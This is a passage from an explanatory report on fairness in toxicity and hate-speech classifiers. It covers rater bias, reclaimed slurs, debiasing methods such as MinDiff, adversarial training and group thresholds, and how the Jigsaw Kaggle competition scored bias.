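The premise that labels depend on raters' beliefs is therefore well supported for racist posts but less so for dialect. For racist posts, this dependence can distort the measured true positive rate (TPR), which equality of opportunity compares across groups. If raters overlook 30 of 100 racist comments and a classifier reproduces their labels, its measured TPR is 100% but its real TPR is 70%. Weak evidence suggests that this happened to Perspective. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), but the difference just missed statistical significance.

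Both studies asked people for their own reactions. Many datasets instead give raters a detailed definition to apply, which probably reduces the influence of their beliefs, but Sap and colleagues point out that such datasets are still biased against AAE.

Identity and general beliefs may also be poor predictors of how someone will rate a particular comment. *Who and What?* (2026) found only two rater characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of its data: whether the rater minded seeing the comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Both are so close to the toxicity judgement itself that they hardly explain it.

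### Raters who share the identity discussed

An obvious response is to ask the people a comment is about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) recruited three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control group of people who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments, two thirds of which mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

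Overall, the rater groups gave very similar ratings. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of LGBTQ raters, so if LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the control group would call about 19% toxic. The control group did not differ significantly from African American raters. The gaps were larger for identity attacks, where the control group's odds were 0.91 times those of LGBTQ raters and 0.94 times those of African American raters.

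Small average differences can hide large disagreements in opposite directions, and some comments did divide the raters. Four of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. All five African American raters, but no control raters, objected to a comment saying that a news story had left out that a killer was black and his victims white. Training on the control group's labels alone could therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

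It is harder to say how common such comments are. For about 12% of comments, the average ratings from African American and control raters differed by at least one point on the four-point scale, and the figure for LGBTQ raters was almost the same. But each average came from only five ratings. If two groups of raters had identical views and individual ratings of a comment typically varied by a point, their averages would still differ by at least a point for more than one comment in ten. Goyal and colleagues did not compare two control groups with each other, so their results don't show how much of the difference is due to identity and how much to chance.

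Outsiders also differ from members of the targeted group in different directions, depending on the group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ones to content targeting Asian people. Using outsiders' labels as ground truth would therefore tend to hide false positives for some groups and missed abuse for others.

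Raters' judgements also decide which comments a test treats as being about a group. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, searched about 19,000 Jigsaw comments that raters had not linked to gender or sexuality and found relevant terms in 3% of them. For example, none of the ten raters had linked a comment about gender dysphoria to LGBTQ people. The search was crude, and also counted "hon" as a slur in "Most liberals are white hon". Baldini and colleagues argue that imperfect identity labels don't invalidate their fairness tests, which seems right if only a few per cent of the labels are wrong.

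### Reclaimed slurs

Sentences with reclaimed slurs are especially hard to give a true label, because whether they are harmful can depend on who wrote them. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, turned tweets by non-binary people into 109 templates and filled them with eight slurs. Each sentence went to two of six transgender and non-binary annotators, who judged whether it was harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it was harmful if the author did not. They called 15.5% of the sentences harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

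The correct label for most of these sentences therefore depends on who wrote them. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, which defined pejorative use of a slur as harmful only when the writer was someone outside the group. GPT-3.5, given the same definition but no information about the author, caught 97% of the sentences that were harmful when written by a group member, with a precision of 18%. By Chouldechova's equation, it must have flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones.

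The annotators agreed on 83% of the sentences when they imagined an author from the group. This suggests that labels from the affected community can be reliable even for slurs. But Dorn and colleagues had chosen uses that were probably not derogatory, and they discarded 88 cases that one annotator labeled harmful and the other harmless.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs and had six to nine untrained members of the affected community judge each set. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want about 0.8.

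| Question | Anti-gay slur | "Bitch" | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed, if the author is a member? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Should a model report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a model report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The annotators came from networks of AI researchers and weren't meant to represent their communities. But a broader sample would hardly be more uniform, so the way they were recruited probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

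It also changes what one can conclude from Chance and Chang's audit of moderation systems, which used the same posts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is also zero when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community's majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the N-word, it was negative for nearly every system and never exceeded 0.04.

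This result is weak evidence that language models misread Black users' posts. The majority vote was on whether each use was reclaimed, and for the N-word the annotators agreed on that question no better than chance. A majority vote among people who agree this little is close to random, so no system could reliably match it. Chance and Chang warn that the task is difficult for people too. The instructions also differed, because the annotators had to assume that the author was a member of the group, and only one of the two prompts told the models to do the same.

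WildGuard's failure doesn't depend on these labels, because it flagged nearly every post.

### When a community disagrees with itself

Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. One annotator took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Knowing the author or the rest of the conversation might have shown which reading was right, so it makes sense to say one of them was wrong.

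Other disagreements would remain no matter how much context was available. One trans participant did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, regarding it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans. Another member of the same broad community might use it affectionately. The two can agree on every fact about a post and still disagree about whether it should stay up.

A tester could treat the majority view within the community as the true label. This gives a definite answer but counts the minority's objections as mistakes. The tester could instead ask whether a post breaks the site's written rules. Raters can then be wrong by misapplying a rule, and a good test can catch those errors. People may still disagree about what the rules should say, but users can at least see that disagreement and contest the rules.

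A third option is to label each post with the share of the community that would report it. If 40% would, the post counts as 0.6 of a harmless post and 0.4 of a toxic one. Suppose a classifier flags a post that 20% would report and leaves up one that 60% would report. Together they count as 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 harmless posts, of which the classifier flagged 0.8, so the FPR is 67%. Chance and colleagues similarly compare Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who would report a post. For the N-word, its identity-attack score was on average 0.42 away from that share if a member had written the post but only 0.14 away if an outsider had, so Perspective in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it.

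This method can reveal a bias without deciding every case, but it can't show that the site wronged a particular author. Equality of opportunity concerns people who deserve the good outcome, and it does not settle cases where informed members of a community disagree about who those people are. Testers can restrict it to posts on which people agree, but that excludes many of the posts over which users and sites disagree.

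### What better labels can fix

Template sentences avoid most of these problems. Hardly anyone would dispute that "I am a gay man" is harmless, so a classifier that flags it has made a mistake whatever the raters believe. Failing on such sentences is strong evidence of a flaw in the classifier, but passing is little evidence that it can handle irony, mock insults or reclaimed slurs, because nobody can write examples of these whose labels are true by construction.

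More raters per comment would make labels depend less on chance. Two widely used datasets average only about four and about six raters per text, even after *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) removed the texts with the fewest raters. If 40% of all potential raters consider a comment toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it toxic 32% of the time. With 101 raters, this happens about 2% of the time. But a large group of raters can still outvote the people who understand a comment best. If a group makes up 13% of raters and all its members consider a comment harmless, the comment will still get a toxic label when 60% of the other raters consider it toxic, because 0.87 × 0.60 is 52%.

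Labels from the affected group prevent this, and they help most where outsiders don't know how a community talks. They do not settle disagreements inside the group, and one group's labels may not help another. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on each set of ratings. The one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was better than the control at telling harmless sentences containing "queer" or "homosexual" from toxic ones. The one trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control for "Muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Collecting such labels also requires people to read abuse about themselves, so the team limited likely toxic comments to 30% of the sample.

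A site could go further and judge each community's comments by that community's own standard. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) presents models that could help by predicting whether a particular rater's group would find a post more or less offensive than the general pool would. Suppose that two communities each post 1,000 similar comments and a classifier flags the 100 bluntest from each. Members of the first community consider 20 of their flagged comments toxic, members of the second consider 80 of theirs toxic, and neither considers any of their unflagged comments toxic. The FPR is then 80/980, or 8%, in the first community and 20/920, or 2%, in the second.

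The first community loses more speech that its members consider acceptable, so they have a real complaint about the gap. To close it, the site would have to leave up comments from one community that it would remove if they came from the other. That is reasonable for separate forums but awkward when both communities write in the same thread.

Any kind of label can be wrong, so testers can also calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS, testing whether the racial disparities would disappear if white defendants really reoffended as often as black defendants. For a toxicity classifier with a measured TPR of 80% and a measured FPR of 5%, the formula from Wang and colleagues shows that the real FPR is twice the measured one if raters mislabel one in fifteen harmless comments as toxic.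 Errors of that size are plausible for AAE. If the raters who knew a tweet's dialect were right about what could offend anyone, about one in seven of the other raters' judgements of harmless AAE tweets were wrong.

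## Ways to make a classifier meet the criterion

A developer who finds unequal error rates can change the training data, the training method, or how scores become decisions. Dixon and colleagues changed the data by adding harmless Wikipedia text containing words such as "gay". That was fairly easy because such text is plentiful and hardly anyone would call it toxic. Unequal error rates for African American English (AAE) are harder to correct because the labels on AAE tweets are in doubt.

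### Filtering and relabelling the data

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested whether a program can remove bias from a dataset by discarding examples. They used the Founta tweets and merged the abusive and hateful ones into a single toxic class.

Filtering is based on the idea that a classifier often gets the easiest examples right by using a shortcut, such as flagging every tweet that contains a swear word. DataMaps trains a classifier once and tracks its confidence in each tweet's label during training. Confidence stays low for "hard" tweets, stays high for "easy" ones and fluctuates for "ambiguous" ones. The developer then trains a new classifier on one of these sets. AFLite instead trains many simple classifiers and discards the tweets that most of them get right. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data with each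 method.

They also tried changing labels, assuming that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English deserve the same label. They had GPT-3 translate the AAE tweets that raters had called toxic. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them.

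| Training data | False positive rate (FPR), AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio of flagging rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Ambiguous third | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 1.80 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
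| Easy third | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 1.93 |
| All tweets, AAE relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

The flagging rates are for a sample of the survey participants' tweets that Sap and colleagues had used. Those tweets have no toxicity labels, so the last column tests demographic parity.

Training on only the hard third of the data lowered the false positive rate for African American English by three percentage points without reducing accuracy. But the classifier also flagged fewer tweets by white authors, and the ratio between the two groups' flagging rates rose. The classifier may simply have become less likely to flag any tweet. Zhou and colleagues report the false positive rate only for African American English, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

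Relabelling did best on both measures, but discarding a random two thirds of the tweets lowered the ratio in the last column almost as much. Relabelling reduced the F1 score from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test tweets kept their old labels, so some of that loss may be cases where the classifier was right and the raters were wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their translation method on a real site, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers as raters instead.

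Careful labels are expensive, so a site might buy a few and combine them with many cheap ones. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato simulated this with about 925,000 news comments in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021). They kept the human labels for 5% of the comments and replaced the rest with the output of half-trained classifiers. Training on all the comments and then again on the human-labeled ones gave an AUC of 94.9%, compared with about 94.2% for training on the human-labeled ones alone.

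The bias hardly changed under any of the strategies tested. A harmless comment that mentioned an identity still got a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that didn't about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. This is less surprising given that the human labels were also biased, though less so than the artificial ones.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

If a classifier can't tell which dialect a tweet is in, it can't penalise the dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to achieve this with adversarial training. One part of their program, the encoder, turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier predicts toxicity from the list, while a second model, the adversary, tries to guess the dialect from it. The encoder and the classifier then learn to minimise

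α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50–50)

Training alternates between improving the adversary and improving the other two. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so most of the weight is on fooling the adversary.

Xia and colleagues judged their method by its false positive rate on African American English tweets, which doesn't quite match what the method does. An encoder that hid the dialect completely would make the classifier flag both dialects at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Equal false positive rates require only that harmless tweets in the two dialects look alike to the classifier.

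On the Founta dataset, the share of AAE tweets wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the Davidson dataset, the share wrongly called offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, which left 49 harmless ones. The rise therefore amounts to about two tweets and provides almost no evidence about the method.

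Training removed only part of the dialect information from the encoder's output. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most ten points, and further training made toxicity detection collapse. Many words that mark a tweet as AAE are also common in the tweets that raters labelled toxic, so removing information about those words also removes much of the information needed to predict the labels.

### Spreading the classifier's attention

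Many repairs for identity terms start from a list of terms, and they can fail when a term is missing from it. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, do without one. BERT represents each word as a weighted mix of all the words in the sentence, and the weights are called attention. If nearly all the weight for "girl" falls on "girl" itself, the classifier is reacting to the word and ignoring its context. The spread of the weights is their entropy,

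H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight on word j. Entropy is highest when every word gets the same weight. The method subtracts a multiple of the average entropy from the training loss, which rewards the classifier for taking in more of the sentence.

On a dataset of misogynistic tweets, this method raised the average BPSN AUC on template sentences from 0.67 to 0.75. BPSN AUC is low when the classifier scores harmless sentences with an identity term higher than toxic sentences without one. The F1 score on ordinary tweets rose slightly. A rival method that uses a list of terms reached 0.77, but only 0.67 when the researchers removed "woman" and "women" from the list. The new method reached only 0.49 in Italian, which is about as good as guessing.

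A better AUC doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful flags. On a third dataset, in which 88% of the tweets were hateful, BPSN AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.71. But the FPR on the templates, calculated from the F1 scores that Attanasio and colleagues report, rose from roughly 26% to roughly 93%. At its default threshold, the repaired classifier flagged nearly everything. A site would have had to raise the threshold a lot to benefit from the higher AUC.

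### A penalty on the gap in false positive rates

None of these methods asks for equal FPRs directly. A fairness penalty does, by adding the gap to the quantity that training minimises. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* uses a penalty called MinDiff, which Prost and colleagues developed at Google:

loss = prediction error + λ × D

D is the distance between the scores of harmless comments about the group and the scores of other harmless comments. The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ produces a smaller gap but more prediction error.

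FPRs themselves won't do for D. They change in jumps as comments cross the threshold, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Comparing average scores isn't enough either. Harmless comments scoring 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two scoring 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 flags half of the first pair and none of the second. MinDiff therefore compares whole distributions, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

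D = average k(g, g′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(g, b)

Here g and g′ are scores of harmless comments about the group, and b and b′ are scores of other harmless comments. The function k measures how close two scores are. One choice is k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / 0.08), which is 1 for equal scores and 0.14 for scores that are 0.4 apart.

Suppose two harmless comments about Muslims score 0.5 and 0.7, and two other harmless comments score 0.1 and 0.3. The average of k is 0.80 within each pair and 0.22 between them, so D = 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44 = 1.16. If training lowers the first two scores to 0.2 and 0.4, the average between the pairs rises to 0.74 and D falls to 0.12. If this change also raises the prediction error from 0.30 to 0.35, the loss with λ = 0.5 still falls from 0.88 to 0.41, so minimizing the loss favors the change.

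D contains no toxic comments, so the penalty targets the author's reading of equality of opportunity and does nothing to stop the classifier from missing more abuse of one group than of another. Its practical advantage is that the developer needs to know the group only for the training comments, not for new ones.

MinDiff needs enough harmless comments from each group. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) applied it to African American English (AAE) in the Founta dataset, which contained only about 200 AAE tweets that raters had called harmless. Over ten runs, the average false positive rate for AAE fell from 23% to 8%, but the average F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.43 and varied widely between runs. In many of the runs, the classifier had evidently stopped flagging almost all comments, toxic ones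 included.

### Searching for trade-offs

A developer has to pick a value such as λ before knowing how it will affect accuracy. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) instead train a program that produces a range of classifiers for people to compare and choose from. Each is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available classifier is fairer without being less accurate. They measure fairness by accuracy parity, for which they built a smooth penalty.

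Their preprint, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, gives figures for BERT on the Davidson dataset:

| Training aim | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, other tweets | FPR, AAE | FPR, other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 92.0% | 88.1% | 94.3% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| Equal weight to both aims | 91.8% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Equal accuracy only | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

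The gap in FPRs shrank from 8.7 points to 1.5 while accuracy fell by half a point, although the penalty didn't target FPRs. That would be a worthwhile trade-off, but the evidence for it is weak. By the team's count, the dataset has 302 harmless AAE tweets, and a fifth of them, about 60, were in the test set, so the fall in the FPR on AAE tweets from 13.3% to 8.8% represents about three tweets.

The gain in accuracy on AAE is also a doubtful improvement. Raters had labelled 97% of these AAE tweets toxic, so accuracy on them is almost the same as the share of "toxic" tweets caught. The classifier had to flag more AAE tweets to raise accuracy from 88% to 91%. If raters were too harsh on AAE, as the experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests, the penalty for unequal accuracy trained the classifier to repeat more of their mistakes.

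### A second opinion for African American English

Halevy and colleagues' own proposal adds a second classifier specialised for AAE. A general classifier first checks every tweet. If it flags a tweet, and the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues gives at least a 60% probability that the tweet is in AAE, the specialised classifier makes the final decision. This classifier was pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled AAE tweets and then trained on the labelled AAE tweets.

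The specialist can only remove flags, so for AAE tweets it can reduce false positives but can also add false negatives. On four pooled datasets, the false positive rate for AAE tweets fell from 30.0% to 27.7%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. On a collection labelled only for hate speech, the rate fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 52% to 80%.

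Some of those misses may be correct decisions. The team read 17 AAE tweets that had been counted as their system's errors, and on six they agreed with the system rather than the raters. However, the specialist learned from the same raters' labels, which limits how far its decisions can differ from theirs.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Retraining is slow and costly, and a site that rents its classifier can't do it. Hardt and colleagues' method avoids retraining by setting a separate threshold for each group and deciding some cases at random. Baldini and colleagues applied it to toxicity classifiers, along with a newer method, Fair Score Transformer, which adjusts the scores and lets the developer choose how much of the gap between groups to leave. Both methods run in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

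Hardt and colleagues' method effectively reduced violations of equalized odds, with some loss of accuracy. The newer method gave mixed results with BERT on Civil Comments. It reduced the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR from 18 points to 8 between comments that mention religion and those that don't, from 10 to 5 for gender, and from 10 to only 9 for race. The gap for comments mentioning LGBT people stayed at 15.

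Small improvements like the one for race could easily be luck. Training starts from random numbers, and changing only these numbers moved the gap on Civil Comments by up to five points. On another dataset, changing them moved one model's gap between 11 and 30 points, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%. A developer could therefore get a fairer classifier by training several and testing each for fairness.

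*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes a method that calculates, for each group, the probability of reversing each kind of decision, then reverses decisions at random with those probabilities. If two people posted the same harmless sentence about the same group, the software could remove one copy and leave the other, which a moderator would struggle to justify in an appeal.

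Even without randomization, group-specific thresholds require the site to know each comment's group. It can search for identity terms, but it usually has to guess an author's dialect or race. Suppose a separate threshold would cut the FPR for AAE comments from 20% to 5%, but the site recognises only 60% of them. The comments it misses still have an FPR of 20%, so the overall FPR for AAE comments is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

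People can also exploit a laxer threshold. If a site flags most comments above 0.8 but comments about Muslims only above 0.9, an insult against Muslims that scores 0.85 stays up. Its author doesn't need to know the rule, because any comment about Muslims gets the higher threshold. To exploit leniency toward AAE, an abuser would have to imitate the dialect, which can also work. In one of the errors Halevy and colleagues list, the dialect model misclassified a racist tweet in mock dialect as AAE, and the specialist removed the tweet's flag.

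Another objection is that treating groups differently is itself unfair. With two thresholds, a site may remove one comment and keep another that is equally hostile and has the same score, because they mention different groups. The best reply is that the same score may not mean the same thing for both groups. If harmless comments about Muslims score too high because of the word "Muslim", a single threshold holds them to a stricter standard, and a second threshold corrects for it. If the scores are calibrated, this reply fails, the objection by Bakalar and colleagues to unequal thresholds applies, and a site would need another reason to use them.

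### Calibration and sending doubtful comments to people

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, a May 2026 study, checked calibration on Civil Comments using DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The study sorted comments into 15 bins by score and averaged the gap between the scores in each bin and the share of comments in that bin that were toxic. The average gap was 1.0 points for comments mentioning no identity, 8.7 for those mentioning white people, 9.6 for those mentioning gay people and 14.4 for those mentioning Jewish people.

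These gaps are probably overstated. If ten comments each have a 30% chance of being toxic, exactly three will be toxic only about a quarter of the time, so small bins look miscalibrated even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. The test set had 18,217 comments that mentioned no identity group and only 83 about Jewish people. The distances of about four points for groups with around 500 comments, such as women and men, are better evidence of a real but modest problem.

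Of the study's two kinds of fairer training, reweighting gives comments from rare groups more weight, and Group DRO keeps raising the weight of whichever group the classifier handles worst. Both raised the BPSN AUC but made toxic comments about groups harder to tell from harmless background comments. For comments mentioning white people, the AUC for that comparison (BNSP) fell from 0.95 to 0.83 with reweighting and 0.86 with Group DRO. Part of the gain for authors thus came from protecting the targets of abuse less well.

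Reweighting tripled the calibration gap for comments mentioning white people, from 7.7 points to 23.2. Group DRO removed the differences in calibration between groups, but only by making the scores about equally unreliable for all of them.

Separate thresholds made little difference in this study. The gap in error rates between comments mentioning white people and the background fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and the gap for comments mentioning Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. The paper concludes that thresholds can't repair a classifier that gives some harmless comments extremely high scores. But the thresholds were chosen to equalize total errors, not FPRs. A site can nearly always lower a group's FPR by raising that group's threshold, so the important measure is how much abuse the higher threshold lets through.

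A site can also let the classifier decide only the clear cases. The study ranked comments by how far their scores were from 0.5 and set aside the closest ones, which a site would send to moderators. These are the results for the ordinary classifier, with gaps measured against comments that mention no identity:

| Decided automatically | Errors, all comments | Gap, white people | Gap, Muslims | Gap, women | Gap, men |
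|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | −0.2 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points | 0.1 points | −0.3 points |

Sending doubtful cases to moderators doesn't help all groups equally. It nearly closed the gaps for women and men and narrowed the one for Muslims. But with 70% of comments decided automatically, the classifier still misjudged about 12% of those mentioning white people, compared with less than 1% overall. It makes many of these mistakes with high confidence, so the comments never reach a moderator. One comment condemning "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" scored 0.88, although raters had labelled it harmless.

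The benefit of sending comments to moderators also depends on how the developer trained the classifier. When it was trained with Group DRO, its error rate on the remaining comments rose as more went to moderators, because its confidence was no longer a good indicator of whether it was right.

Error rates also don't account for the delay when comments wait for a moderator. A site that holds comments for review should therefore compare how often it holds harmless comments from each group, just as it would compare wrongful removals. The study also makes no assumptions about moderators' mistakes, which may resemble those of the raters.

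### Repairing language models

When the classifier is a language model, the easiest repair is to ask for fairness in the prompt. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* tested this on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The researchers tried a general request to be "as fair as possible", one about religion, and one that named the group. Some of the prompts narrowed the gap but made the model less accurate, and others did the opposite. The FPR for comments about Muslims and about Jews remained roughly 40% higher than for comments about Christians.

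The failure makes sense because a gap in false positive rates is measured across thousands of decisions, while the model processes one comment at a time. Even a model that follows instructions well can't determine from a single comment whether it has been flagging comments that mention one religion too often.

Methods developed for older classifiers worked better. A simple classifier trained on PaLM 2's internal representations was more accurate than the prompted model but had larger gaps. Its FPR was 124% higher for comments about Muslims than for comments about Christians. Adding the MinDiff penalty narrowed the gaps without much loss of AUC.

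If a site can't retrain its model, it can correct the model's answers with a small add-on. For example, if the model gives a comment a 60% chance of being toxic, the log-odds are 0.41. An add-on that contributes −1 lowers them to −0.59, which is a probability of 36%. Training keeps the corrected answers close to the model's original ones while bringing the scores of harmless comments about different groups together. The add-on doesn't require a group label for a new comment. An add-on trained for the small PaLM 2 also narrowed the gap in the large one, though with a bigger loss of AUC. The site must be able to see the model's probabilities, so the method doesn't work with a service that returns only "toxic" or "not toxic".

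PaLM 2 is several generations old, and even the 2026 study used DistilBERT, a small model of an older kind. The closest evidence for current language models is Wang and Song's test from September 2026, in which a fuller definition of hate speech narrowed one gap a little and widened another. This result agrees with the older finding that prompts are an unreliable way to equalize error rates. The penalty and the add-on still need a comparable test on current models.

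Such a test would need many harmless comments from each group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audited a recent classifier for TikTok videos and compared clips by language. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips (17%) whose language the software couldn't identify and 4 of 46 harmless English clips (9%). With so few clips, the difference could easily be chance.

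Before classification, the software keeps only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text. This limit cuts off more of a Vietnamese clip than of an English one. No threshold or penalty can make up for the missing text, so the obvious repair is to raise the limit.

### Whether fixes for identity terms also fix dialect

Zhou and colleagues found that the classifier trained on the easy third of the tweets had the lowest FPR for tweets with neutral identity terms (5.9%, compared with 10.2% for the original classifier) but the highest FPR for AAE (19.5%, compared with 16.8%). Training on the hard third lowered both rates, but it also increased the ratio of African American to white authors' flagging rates.

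Halevy and colleagues tested explanation regularization on AAE. The method was designed for identity terms and penalizes a classifier for letting certain words count too heavily on their own. With one version of it, the FPR for AAE fell from 22.9% to 20.6% on the Founta dataset but rose from 30.0% to 39.2% on the four pooled datasets. The drop on Founta amounts to less than one tweet, because that test set had only 17 harmless AAE tweets.

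A fix for identity terms may help with dialect, but a developer can't count on it. An identity term is a single word, and to stop the classifier reacting to it, a developer can find thousands of plainly harmless sentences that contain it. Dialect involves spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and the datasets lack examples labelled harmless, since raters labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in one of them toxic. Relabelling addresses that shortage directly, which may be why it lowered the FPR for AAE more than any of the automatic methods Zhou and colleagues compared it with.

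## Why abusive-language research has rarely tested for fairness

Most studies of abusive language don't measure unequal error rates, which developers need to know about before they can repair them. The best available count comes from a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy, which Vergani (2026) summarises in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* Iftikhar and Ayyasamy checked 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 against ten quality criteria. Only 20 of the 56 (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% reported their computational requirements.

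### How rare the tests are

Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a fairness evaluation. If half of the 56 studies were published after 2022, the share rose from about a quarter to almost half. With so few studies, chance would produce a difference of that size almost one time in ten, so the improvement is probably real. "Rarely" therefore describes the earlier research better than the recent work, if any kind of bias test counts as a fairness evaluation.

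Equality of opportunity is a narrower test that compares error rates across groups. Some of the 20 studies may have compared only flagging rates, which tests demographic parity, so probably well under 20 fully reported error rates by group.

Searching for the phrase "equality of opportunity" would miss some of these studies, because researchers often run the test under another name. In their survey of the field, *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) describe several such comparisons as measuring "error disparity". Huang and others (2020) compared true and false positive and negative rates across demographic groups in a multilingual collection of tweets. Gencoglu (2020) used differences in error rates as a constraint during training. Davani and others (2020) compared true positive and true negative rates for hate speech against different groups.

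### A competition that scored bias

The largest effort came a year earlier, in 2019, when Jigsaw ran a public competition on the machine learning contest site Kaggle, using about two million comments from Civil Comments. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to slides from a talk published by Data Council, a data engineering conference organiser.

The competition put bias into the score itself. As *MAFIA* (2024), a paper on making language models more inclusive, explains, the score combined the overall AUC with three AUCs for each identity. These were the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs that Borkan and colleagues had proposed. The grading code in MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions that OpenAI uses to test AI agents, covers nine identities and gives each of the four parts a weight of one quarter:

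score = ¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ × M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ × M(BNSP AUCs)

M(m₁, …, m₉) = ((m₁⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

M is an average that gives more weight to low values. Suppose an entry has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.75 for Muslims, which means it often scores harmless comments about Muslims above toxic comments on other subjects. The ordinary average is 0.928, but M is 0.908, so a team loses more for failing one group badly than it would under an ordinary average. Even so, its final score is only about 0.01 lower than if it had reached 0.95 for all nine identities.

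A high score in the competition did not show that a classifier satisfied equality of opportunity. The competition left out two of the five measures that Borkan and colleagues had proposed, the average equality gaps, which are the ones they tie to that criterion. In the earlier example, the classifier that scores one group's comments slightly too high would get the maximum score of 1, even though its false positive rates are unequal at low thresholds.

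Baldini and colleagues used the same comments to measure equalized odds, so the data did allow a direct test. Google also released a beta toolkit for computing fairness metrics in 2019, and TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* (2019) presents it with Jigsaw's comments as a case study. A lack of data or tools therefore explains little of the neglect after 2019, at least for English comments that mention common identities.

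### What rankings reward

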